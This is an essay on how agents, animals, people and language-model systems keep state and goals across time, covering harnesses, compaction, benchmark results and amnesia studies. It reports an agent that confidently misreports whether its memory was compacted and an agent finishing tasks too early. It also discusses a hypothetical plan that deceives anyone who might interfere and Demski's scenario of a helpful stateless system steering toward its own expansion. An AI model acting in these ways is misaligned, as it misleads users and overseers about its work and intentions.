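This is a good answer to the charge that the table only repeats its authors' thoughts, because the table can be built without anyone having thought of the replies. It's less effective against Block's main thesis, that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. The conversion preserves the replies but replaces the reasoning with a search for the right entry. Someone who agrees with Block can say that the reasoning took place while the other program was building the table.

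Block extends his example to a robot. If its senses have finite resolution, it can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, and a table can list a movement for each. He grants that this robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation, but denies that it is intelligent. If agency depends only on bringing about outcomes across varied circumstances, the robot is an agent for the period its table covers, since the table contains a suitable response even if somebody knocks a parcel out of its grip. But Block's argument does apply to agency under definitions that specify how an agent chooses, such as Foster's, which requires a component that works out courses of action while the system runs.

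### Trails and external bits

Many ants lay chemical trails that lead others to food. An ant can benefit from other ants' journeys just by following the strongest scent, and the trail fades if no ant renews it. *Societal Implicit Memory and his Speed on Tracking Extrema over Dynamic Environments*, which presents a search algorithm modelled on ants, describes the ants' environment as an external memory that changes over time. Biologists call this coordination through the environment *stigmergy*, a term that Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites build.

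In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling tested whether an artificial agent could learn to leave such marks for itself. In one problem, a cart has to travel along a line of five locations from an unloading point to a loading point and back. It can't observe whether it is loaded, so between the two ends it can't tell which way to go. The researchers added one bit outside the policy. The policy received this bit along with the cart's observation, and could use a step to set or clear it.

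The solution is to set the bit at the unloading point and go right while it is set, then clear it at the loading point and go left. The researchers didn't program this rule. They ran two learning methods 50 times each, with 1,000 trips per run, and most runs settled on the shortest possible trip, which takes nine steps. When they added a second loading point that brought a penalty, one method no longer found a good policy consistently, because it penalised every choice on a bad trip equally. An agent that has somewhere to write therefore won't necessarily learn to use it well.

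Peshkin and his co-authors call the policy the "internal agent" and the policy with its bits the "entire agent". They point out that, given enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the internal agent makes the entire agent behave optimally. So the cart has one bit of memory if we mean the entire agent, and none if we mean only the internal agent.

The bit in that experiment exists only to store information. Martin and colleagues studied a trail that was a side effect of movement: a noisy path that appeared behind their simulated agent as it crossed the grid, then gradually faded. Agents with 256 weights per action that could see their own trail did at least as well as larger agents that saw no path, although nothing in the reward encouraged them to leave or follow one. The evidence was weaker for agents with 400 weights.

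Their test, however, detects any help from the surroundings that reduces the number of weights an agent needs, whether or not that help is memory. Fixed geometric landmarks also let smaller agents match larger ones, but a landmark that was there from the start holds no information about where the agent has been. The fading trail is a better example of external memory because the agent's own movements produce it.

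### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a record outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and goes there too.

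We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what biological memory does for her. They see no reason to exclude a process from thinking because it happens outside the head, if it would count as part of thinking inside it. They count Otto's notebook, though not every written record, because it is reliably with him, he can consult it easily and he trusts its entries without checking them. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, but they are less sure that this is necessary.

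Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make the main objection, which is that the argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. In their example, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room's temperature changes, but this close connection doesn't make the bending extend into the room. They also argue that, unlike thoughts, the words in a notebook have meaning only because people have given it to them.

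Clark replied that the argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto, not merely on its connection to him. His reply answers the comparison with the thermostat but leaves a dispute over how similar the notebook's role has to be to that of biological memory. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, for example, and a notebook has no such pattern. The two sides disagree about whether the record is part of Otto, but both can accept that he needs one to reach the museum.

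A language model's transcript is even easier to access than Otto's notebook, since the loop includes it in every call. But Otto has a mind without the notebook, and he has to remember that he owns the notebook. Clark and Chalmers start with a person and ask how far the person's mind extends, so their argument can't show that a model and a transcript together make a mind. It does support the weaker conclusion that the transcript isn't excluded from the agent just because it is outside the model.

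### Are language-model agents "ontologically stateless"?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue instead that agents built on language models remain "ontologically stateless" even with external memory, because the memory never updates the model. It only adds text to the next input, so they call it "just another form of context".

Perrier and Bennett's larger concern is identity. They hold that an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent over time and across sessions, and be consistent. They say that when two language-model agents share one model but use different or overlapping memory stores, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system. An agent can also switch stores during a task, or produce output that contradicts its own records.

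Perrier and Bennett are right that the model stays stateless, but the whole system has a state. A computer also has a state, even though the files on its disk don't alter its processor. If the delivery robot's transcript lists the parcel as outside room 12, the robot can go there to collect it. If an operator changes the entry to room 14, the robot may go to room 14 instead. The transcript is therefore part of the system's state. Perrier and Bennett could define the agent as the model alone and deny that this state belongs to it, but their subject is agents that include memory and tools.

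Some of Perrier and Bennett's other evidence concerns reliability, since a system that contradicts its records has a state but uses it badly. Random variation is also separate from statelessness, because a loop can reuse the same random numbers. They allow that future models might have state built in, but moving state into the model wouldn't necessarily make it more reliable. In ForkWorld, the agent that received its last three steps as input did better than either agent with a recurrent network.

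The point about shared models is more persuasive. When one program plays two games of chess by post, we can tell there are two games because their positions are separate. We could likewise count agents by their separate states. But if two loops write to the same file, each can change what the other does next, and it may be unclear how many agents there are. Perrier and Bennett have found a real difference between these systems and most animals, but it comes from the systems' ability to share and exchange state, not from a lack of state.

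### What still depends on where the state is

Two systems that behave identically when left alone can respond very differently to interference. Waites built a second process that monitors how much text an agent has accumulated. Past a threshold, such as 150,000 tokens, the process pauses the agent, copies its memory, has another model summarise the copy, replaces the original with the summary and lets the agent resume. The agent has no part in the decision, and in Waites's test it denied that its memory had been replaced.

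Anyone with the same access could insert into the transcript a promise that the model never made, and the model has no separate record to check it against. Ants can be deceived in a similar way, because they respond to a change from outside as if the colony had caused it. A recurrent network's state is harder to read and to edit deliberately than a transcript. In ForkWorld, the researchers had to analyse the agents' internal activity statistically to find out which version of the controls an agent had discovered. A transcript would have shown which control the agent pressed and which way it moved.

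An operator can also copy a transcript into two loops to get two runs with the same past, or delete the latest steps and try again from an earlier point. After a complete reset, the function is as it was before the run. The same is true of a recurrent network in a computer, since a programmer can save and restore its numbers, but not of a slime mould, which records where it found food in the shape of its body.

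Capacity differs too. A recurrent network has a fixed number of values in which to store the past, while a transcript grows until it fills the context window. In March 2026, Waites put the usual limit at 200,000 tokens, with perhaps a million for the most advanced models. Thirty academic papers, at about 10,000 tokens each, would exceed the lower figure. Files can hold far more, but the loop has to select what to put in the window.

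Some services also store the results of processing the beginning of a transcript, which Waites says can make that part ten times cheaper to reuse. This cache persists between calls, but the service can recalculate all of it from the text, so deleting it raises the cost without removing any information about the past.

The remaining difference is whether experience changes the weights. Martin and colleagues' agents chose each action from the current observation alone, but they were learning throughout, so their weights changed as they explored. Those weights were a second record of the past, alongside the trail. We can still write a learning agent as a stateless function, but the loop then has to carry the weights *w* as well as the other state:

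step(*s*, *w*, *x*) = (*s′*, *w′*, *y*)

A typical language-model agent passes only text from one step to the next, and its weights stay fixed while it works. It can use a lesson from one task in the next only if the loop, a file or somebody outside the loop has kept a record of it. An agent that updates its weights can improve with practice even if nobody keeps a transcript, but an operator who wants to undo what it has learned needs a copy of the old weights.

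## How well do language models act when their only memory is text passed back to them?

Language models can complete very long tasks with no memory except text, as long as the text contains what the next action depends on. In some tasks, a description of the current situation is enough, and it fits easily into a single call. In others, the relevant facts are spread over a history longer than the context window, so the model or the program around it has to choose which to keep.

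### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. Engineers call the software that runs the loop a *harness*. A single turn has four steps:

1. The harness sends the model one long text, which contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's request and the transcript so far.
2. The model returns some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running the tests.
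3. The harness carries out the request, since the model can only produce text.
4. The harness adds the model's output and the tool's result to the transcript.

The next turn begins with the longer transcript. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer without requesting a tool.

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the input for the hundredth call is 200,000 tokens long, and the hundred inputs add up to 10.1 million. Most of that is repeated text, so services store part of the computation and reuse it. At each layer, a transformer computes two lists of numbers for every token, its *keys* and *values*, and uses them when it processes later tokens. These depend only on that token and the text before it, so the same opening always produces the same keys and values, and caching them gives the model no information beyond the text.

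A model's cache is not a separate memory as long as the old text stays in the input. If a harness deleted the first half of a transcript but kept the cached numbers for the second half, the cache would become a separate memory, because the model computed those numbers with the first half in its input and they would still contain traces of it.

When the transcript reaches the limit of the context window, the harness can drop the oldest messages, which loses whatever was in them. It can also replace them with a summary written by a model, which engineers call *compaction*, but this loses whatever the summary leaves out. Or it can keep records in files for the model to read when they are relevant, which depends on the model opening the right file.

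### A million moves of a puzzle

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires none of this. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Other researchers had earlier asked models to write out every move in one go. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

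Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for each move. Every call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the loop passes to the next call. The strategy works for any even number of disks. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With two disks, the first call moves the small disk to the middle peg, the second moves the large disk to the third peg, and the third puts the small disk on top of it.

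Twenty disks on three pegs have about 3.5 billion legal positions, so 32 bits can record the position. The strategy uses the previous move only to tell whether the smallest disk moves next, which takes one more bit. The loop therefore has to carry only about 33 bits between moves, however many moves have been made. A player could work out the right move from the position alone, but the rule would be more complicated.

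The difficulty is reliability. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, a run of a million moves is almost certain to fail. There was no physical puzzle to look at, so a wrong position from one call would also go into the next. The researchers' solution is to ask for the same move several times and accept an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

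*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

For *p* = 0.999, this gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of an error at one move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model always made the same mistake in a given position, more votes would only confirm it. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model, twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. They used this model for the full run with a lead of three, which took at least three million answers. They discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers tended to come with confused reasoning.

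The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One move needed 18 votes, because in several answers the model mistook the largest disk on a peg for the top one. Discarding suspicious answers also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, so the errors were not completely independent.

Voting is affordable only because each call makes so few moves. Two long sequences of moves rarely match exactly, and the researchers calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

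This is strong evidence that an unreliable stateless function can serve as a step function for a very long computation. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the strategy was supplied and an ordinary program could solve the puzzle instantly. The researchers wanted to test execution separately from planning. The puzzle they chose also determined in advance what each call needed to receive.

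### Reasoning with the earlier working deleted

Nobody can list in advance what the next step of a difficult mathematics problem will need. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and each new token normally depends on all the working so far. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model loses most of that working.

The Delethink method lets a model write about 8,000 tokens, then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens of the working (which may contain a plan), and the last 4,000 tokens. The model continues from there. After five such stretches it has written up to 24,000 tokens, but it has never had more than about 8,000 of them in its input. The method clears the cache at every deletion and reprocesses the remaining text, so this text is the only link between stretches.

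The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters in this way, adjusting its weights according to whether its final answers were right. They trained a second copy that kept all its working, up to the same total of 24,000 tokens. On competition mathematics problems, the copy with bounded memory did as well as the second copy or better. A third copy, which could write only 8,000 tokens in total, scored 5.5% lower. The extra working therefore helped, even though the copy with bounded memory could never read all of it at once.

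With half the window and 2,000 tokens carried over, the model did slightly worse. With a quarter of the window and 1,000 tokens carried over, it started much lower and stayed behind throughout training, although it still improved on the original model.

The bounded copy also continued to improve when the researchers let it write more than it had in training, up to 128,000 tokens, while the copy that kept everything stopped improving at around 24,000. A likely reason is that only the second copy's inputs grew longer than any it was trained on.

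Larger models could do much the same without training in Delethink. With a window of 16,000 tokens, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B came close to its normal performance. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it solved 161 with Delethink and 159 without. With a window of 8,000 tokens, it did worse than normal.

Aghajohari and colleagues then looked for a task on which the method would fail, and chose crosswords. A solver has to keep the grid and all the words found so far, which can take more room than the carried text allows. In many mathematics problems, an intermediate result can replace the working that led to it, but a crossword solver can discard much less because every word constrains the ones that cross it. The untrained models remained competitive on 7 × 7 puzzles, though the researchers say the method's limits were evident.

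### One model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. The current screen shows where things are but not what the player has learned about them, so the player has to remember the results of earlier experiments.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind the test, reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context management designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

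Both harnesses provide memory, so the comparison is between two ways of keeping information from earlier turns. Astra's notes on the standard harness were compact. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that it was carrying nothing. Other notes listed the lengths of moving parts, the coordinates of controls and the next few steps of a plan. The notes amount to a belief state that the model wrote for itself in its own shorthand.

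The two headline scores also differ in another setting. ARC Prize obtained 62.7% with the model's reasoning effort at its maximum and 99.9% with it one step below "xhigh". Its full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
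| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is at least 35 percentage points at every level, so the difference in effort doesn't explain it. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, and the standard harness's odd result for "low" suggests that individual scores may not be very reliable. Still, six large gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. The second harness's higher scores didn't come from using more computation either. At maximum effort it cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the standard one. On games that both solved, it used 49% fewer tokens.

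A better record of the past is the most plausible cause, but these figures can't separate the effect of preserved reasoning from that of compaction. The gap was 61.5 points even with no reasoning effort, when there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so the handling of the conversation may account for much of it. Astra may also have done worse on the standard harness partly because it was less familiar with that format.

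OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation and with long conversations summarised. It had tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games in July. At that time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model still received past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

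OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The weights and the games were the same, so the comparison helps show how much the two changes contribute together. But OpenAI published no separate score for each change, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it recommends both settings to its customers.

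Better memory explains only part of the progress on these games. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. This 55-point gain came from the newer model, and it is larger than the 36 points that Astra gained at maximum effort from the change of harness.

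The memory also does not have to be a long transcript. Tufa Labs' winning entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* uses a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python code. Its harness continually removes the oldest messages, so the game can go on indefinitely without filling the context window. The program's variables hold the state of the game, so the model can still look it up after those messages are removed.

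### Projects resumed from files

A large software project takes more work than fits in any single context window. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deals with this. The agent has to work in separate sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Anthropic compares this to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing of the previous shift.

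According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of Anthropic's work, agents that lost their memory between sessions left features incomplete, repeated earlier work or declared the project finished too soon. In Anthropic's solution, an "initializer" agent uses the first session to turn the user's request into a list of features and set up a progress file and a repository that stores successive versions of the code. In every later session, a coding agent makes limited progress, tests the program in a web browser and leaves the code and records in good order for the next session. With these records, Claude built working web applications over many sessions.

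The feature list is particularly useful against the last of these failures. A half-built program may run well, so an agent that inspects only the code can't tell whether the user wanted anything more. The list records what the user wanted, just as tape on the doors marks which rooms the delivery robot has tried. This evidence is a developer's account of its own product rather than a controlled experiment, but the failures are the ones we would expect when a new session can't recover relevant information from earlier ones.

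Passing more text back to a model doesn't always improve how it acts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company's engineers had the harness reset the context before that happened. They also warn that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, which can go out of date as models improve.

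Another measure of such systems is the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports each model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

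Fixed weights and carried text are evidently enough for some tasks that would take a person two working days. But the horizon doesn't measure how much memory those tasks require, because the 16 hours are the person's time, and an agent may finish sooner with a transcript that fits in one context window. METR also gives no score for the same model with its memory removed, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 and Delethink experiments.

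### What a summary leaves out

A summary can contain everything an agent needs for its task and still leave the agent mistaken about its own past. Waites found this when he tested his compaction process with the threshold set to zero, so that a single message would trigger it. The process reduced 3,404 tokens to a 541-token summary.

Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent correctly explained what compaction was but said it had not happened yet. Asked whether its context contained a summary, it said yes and described the contents accurately. When Waites asked how the summary had got there, the agent said the system had provided it at the start of the conversation as a kind of briefing, and it repeated this when he pressed it.

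The agent's explanation was wrong but consistent with the text it had received. A new conversation that began with a written briefing could have given it much the same input, and the tag marking the text as a summary didn't record how the text came to be there. Different histories could therefore look alike to the agent, as in the tasks where an agent without memory can't tell two places apart. Its confidence was a separate failure, because it could have answered that it didn't know.

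Waites fixed the error by adding one line of metadata to the user's message, stating how many times the process had compacted the context. With the same model and prompts, the agent then reported one compaction during the session. He recommends also supplying the current time and the amount of text in the window, because the model otherwise has no information that a user has been away for two hours or that its context is nearly full. This informal test with one agent shows that a single missing fact was enough to cause the error, but not how often models make it.

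Losing a fact about the user can matter more. Waites imagines somebody who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. Successive summaries keep the sport but drop the gambling problem, so when the user asks for betting tips, the chatbot gives them. He suggests that this kind of context loss explains some news reports of chatbots directing people with gambling addictions to casinos, but he offers no conversation logs to confirm it. His remedy is *pinning*, in which the user or the agent marks a document as important and the harness copies it word for word into the new context after every compaction. Pinning would preserve the remark about gambling only if the user or the agent marked it before a summary left it out.

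## Can a goal last longer than the memory of the system that pursues it?

A goal can last longer than a system's memory of events because the system can keep the two in different places. In Waites's gambling example, the summaries drop the user's remark, but the harness sends the chatbot's standing instructions with every call, so they remain. Something still has to preserve the goal, and a lasting goal is little help with a task that depends on what the system has already done, such as the delivery robot's search for its key. Memory can also exist without a goal, as in a security camera that holds a year of recordings.

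### Where a goal can persist

Training can put a goal into a model's weights. If developers have trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, it refuses them in every new conversation, even though it has no record of earlier refusals. The two-rule thermostat's target temperature likewise persists in its design.

A loop can instead include the goal in every call. In the million-move puzzle, the goal lasted for the whole run because every input included the strategy for reaching it.

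Notes can carry a goal across a longer gap. A shopper who has forgotten what she planned to bake can still buy the flour on her list, and Anthropic's coding agents resume a project from a feature list written in an earlier session. A change in the surroundings can work too. Someone who leaves a library book against the front door can forget overnight that she meant to return it and still do so, because she has to pick it up on her way out.

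Each record depends on a system that responds to it appropriately. The book by the door works as a reminder only because its borrower knows what to do with a library book, so part of the goal is in the record and part is in the reader. The goal's location also determines how widely it applies. A goal in a model's weights is present in every copy and every session, while a goal in a file affects only the runs that read it.

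### Intentions as lasting decisions

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Suppose a man wants to visit his sister on Saturday and also to go to a concert that evening, but he can't do both. Once he decides on the visit, he stops comparing it with the concert. He has to work out how to get there, and he turns down a lunch that would make him miss his train, without asking whether he would enjoy the lunch more. His sister can buy food for two because she can count on him to come.

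Bratman's explanation starts from people's limited time and information. They can't weigh every option again at each moment, and they have to make some decisions early because tickets sell out and other people need to make plans. An intention settles a question and keeps it settled unless something relevant changes, such as a train being cancelled. Intentions are usually partial, so the man can decide now that he will go and choose a present later. An intention can also settle a choice between options a person wants equally, such as two equally convenient trains.

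On this account, an intention is a lasting state, since a decision made on Monday has to affect what the man does on Saturday. That state can be stored outside his head. Suppose he writes "Visiting my sister on Saturday, 9:40 train" and then forgets the decision completely. When he reads the note, he can buy the ticket, decline the lunch and catch the train. The note functions as the intention as long as he treats it as a decision. If he treats it only as evidence that he once liked the idea, he will compare the visit with the concert every time he reads it, and may reach a different answer each time. The planner that kept switching a lamp on and off had the same problem.

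A short note is less useful when circumstances change. If the railway cancels the 9:40, the man could take a bus, go on Sunday or give up, and the best choice depends on why he was going. A person with ordinary memory would usually remember the reason. He could add "for her birthday" to the note, but he would have to foresee which reasons might matter. Someone could also tamper with the note as easily as with a model's transcript.

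Finally, he needs a habit of acting on his notes. A second note telling him to follow the first wouldn't help if he ignored notes. A written plan can therefore serve many of an intention's functions, but only if the reader's readiness to follow plans persists in some other form, such as habit or trained weights. A philosopher who thinks that only a mental state can be an intention could say that the man forms a new intention whenever he reads the note, but his behaviour would be the same.

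### What people with amnesia keep

Some brain injuries destroy a person's memory of events but leave much else intact, so they partly test how far goals depend on such memory. The best-known case in this research is K.C., who injured his head in a motorcycle accident in 1981, at age 30, and afterwards could not recall a single specific event from his past. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) reports that his mind also went blank when he tried to imagine what he might do in the future. This led the psychologist Endel Tulving to suggest that people need to remember past episodes to imagine future ones.

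K.C. had lost *episodic memory*, the ability to recall particular events from his own life, but he kept *semantic memory*, which is general knowledge, including facts about oneself. *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) reports that he had an IQ of 99 and scored 57 out of 60 on a naming test. When Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know, but he could still repeat the question. According to WashU's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’*, he also understood that past events influence the future and can't be changed.

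The philosopher Carl Craver argues that if K.C. had no understanding of time, he would have acted as if only the present mattered. Kwan tested this with K.C. and five other men with amnesia. She first measured how well they could recall past events and imagine future ones. Using single words as cues, each man described five events from his past and five that might happen to him, with five minutes for each. Kwan then counted the details specific to each event.

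The men then chose between hypothetical sums of money, such as $50 now or $100 in a year. The delayed reward was either $100 or $2,000, and the delay ranged from one week to ten years. The program adjusted the choices after each answer, and after six answers it could estimate the immediate sum that the person considered equal to the delayed reward. People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call *temporal discounting*. Someone who cared only about the present would take almost any immediate sum over a delayed reward.

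The table gives each man's percentile relative to healthy controls. A higher figure in the fourth column means more patience. The last column covers a later experiment with reminders of future events.

| Patient | Detail in past events | Detail in future events | Patience for $100 | Effect of reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | below 1st | below 1st | 50th | 5th |
| D.A. | 3rd–4th | 4th–5th | 79th–81st | 18th |
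| D.G. | below 1st | below 1st | 37th–39th | 73rd–75th |
| L.D. | 1st–2nd | 18th–19th | 27th–30th | 30th–32nd |
| B.L. | 2nd | 7th–8th | 50th | 88th–90th |
| S.N. | 3rd–4th | 2nd | 25th–27th | 27th–30th |

All six men discounted delayed rewards at normal rates, for both $100 and $2,000. Kwan, Craver and colleagues had already reported this result for K.C. in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (2011). In informal interviews after the task, D.A. said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, and most of the others described a gut feeling. K.C. supposed he would put the money in the bank. None reported spontaneously imagining how he would spend it.

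The men also chose normally between a certain sum and a larger but uncertain one. K.C. even showed a common inconsistency in such choices. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair is just the first with both chances divided by four. One explanation is that people imagine how much they would regret losing a certain prize. If so, somebody who can't imagine his own future shouldn't show the pattern. Craver, Cova and colleagues tested this prediction with K.C. in *An Allais paradox without mental time travel*. He did show the pattern, so anticipated regret of that kind can't be the whole explanation.

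Kwan's next experiment took place at least a month after the first set of delayed choices. Before choosing, each participant thought of a personal event that might happen at the time of the delayed reward, such as an anniversary. These reminders made healthy controls more willing to wait. They had an average or above-average effect on four of the six patients, a slightly smaller effect on D.A., and hardly any on K.C. by comparison. K.C. and D.A. had the most widespread damage to the brain's memory regions, so the effect may depend on tissue or knowledge that the others had kept. The evidence on reminders is mixed, because Daniela Palombo and colleagues had found that amnesic patients were impaired on a delayed-choice task that required imagining events.

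In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues argue that patients' normal choices without reminders suggest people don't need to imagine detailed future events to value future rewards. That conclusion is well supported for hypothetical money. Kwan also notes that repeated testing doesn't systematically change how steeply patients or controls discount rewards. A patient's preferences can therefore stay much the same between sessions even if he can't recall the first one. Those preferences presumably depend on knowledge and dispositions that the injury spared.

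But valuing the future is only part of pursuing a goal over time. Each choice in these tests appeared in full on one screen, and nobody had to act on it a week later. The patients had serious difficulties outside the laboratory, since Kwan included only people whose cognitive problems made it hard for them to hold a full-time job. They also found it harder than the controls to think of future events for the reminders. Kwan let everyone consult calendars and electronic devices, which helped a great deal, and S.N.'s mother supplied several of his events, so the patients' plans had partly survived outside their own memories.

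### When people have to live through the wait

When people with amnesia make normal choices about hypothetical money, they may be relying on what they learned before their injury. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing such choices with ones that had immediate consequences. They studied 16 healthy controls and seven people with amnesia from damage that included the hippocampus, a brain structure important for episodic memory.

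In the new task, participants could either see a photograph immediately with thick lines covering part of it or wait between 1 and 25 seconds to see all of it. They experienced the result of every choice. The researchers made sure that choosing the covered photograph didn't shorten the session or let anyone see more pictures, so its only advantage was that it appeared sooner.

With hypothetical money, the two groups made similar choices. With photographs, the patients responded much less to the length of the wait than the controls did, and tended to keep choosing the full picture as the delay grew. The value of the full picture crossed the halfway point of the scale within the range of delays for 13 of the 16 controls, but for only two of the seven patients. A lack of interest in the pictures doesn't explain the difference, because in a separate task without delays, both groups found the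 photographs about equally pleasant and had similarly strong preferences for the less covered ones.

Patt and colleagues suggest that people can answer questions about money from general knowledge, but have to work out the value of a new experience as they go and may need the hippocampus to use earlier trials. A trained model with no record of the current run is in a similar position to the amnesic patients. When waits were long, the patients mistakenly waited more readily than the controls, which doesn't fit the idea that amnesia traps people in the present.

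The sample was small, and three patients had to repeat a session because their first answers failed the validity checks. An analysis of all the original data gave much the same result. Together with Kwan's studies, this study suggests that a person can keep a stable regard for the future without episodic memory but may be worse at adjusting it to recent experience.

### Services with an end built in

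If the danger from an AI system comes from lasting goals, developers might avoid it by building systems whose goals end with each task. Eric Drexler developed this idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of his 2019 report of the same name, defines a service as an AI system that produces limited results for a task, using limited resources and time. A translation service may need detailed knowledge of history and engineering, but its task ends when it returns the translation.

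The time limit matters because many dangerous strategies take a long time to produce benefits. An agent with a goal for the next ten years may benefit from first acquiring money, computers or influence. A system that only has to translate a page in the next minute normally has no reason to pursue them, because they would not help in time. Drexler also separates skill from learning. Developers can train a system and then run it without further changes to its weights. He expected a collection of such services, including some that create new services, to be able to do any task a single general agent could.

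The summary's author objects that a trained policy with access to external memory could carry out a planning process of its own after training ends. In the discussion below the summary, Wei Dai asks why a service that writes a plan to cure cancer would be safe just because it stops when the plan is finished. The plan could include deceiving anyone who might interfere, and somebody could build a system to carry out the plan automatically. Rohin Shah replies that the harmful subgoals would belong to the plan and not to the service, and that this seems easier to address, but he admits he can't really say why.

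Wei Dai's example is like the written intention, except that a different system reads it. A service can end on time and leave behind a goal that another system pursues for years. Limiting the service is therefore not enough without also limiting what its output can cause. Having a person read and approve the plan is one such limit, but the developer in Wei Dai's example had removed that step to save time.

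### Many short sessions with one disposition

In 2023, Gerald Monroe and the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski debated whether a system with at least human-level abilities would be dangerous if it kept no state between sessions. Monroe described a machine that receives a task, returns an answer and keeps no memory of the session after it closes. He pointed out that large technology companies build their services from stateless parts because accumulated state makes software unreliable. He thought the desire for power probably comes from a goal with a lasting counter, such as the total amount of money made. He argued that a system without a counter gains nothing when the world changes in its favour, that its developers may have replaced it by then anyway, and that the lasting agenda would belong to the people using it.

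Demski answered by describing a hypothetical future ChatGPT that is as able as a skilled human at everything, has no persistent memory and sincerely tries to help. Millions of people, including OpenAI staff, ask it for advice. It learned in training that systems like it are useful, so in each session it tends to recommend using them more widely and improving them. The sessions share no memory, but their recommendations favor the same outcome. After ten years, he argued, the system could have great influence and its developers could be ready to build a far more capable successor, without any malice or secret plan.

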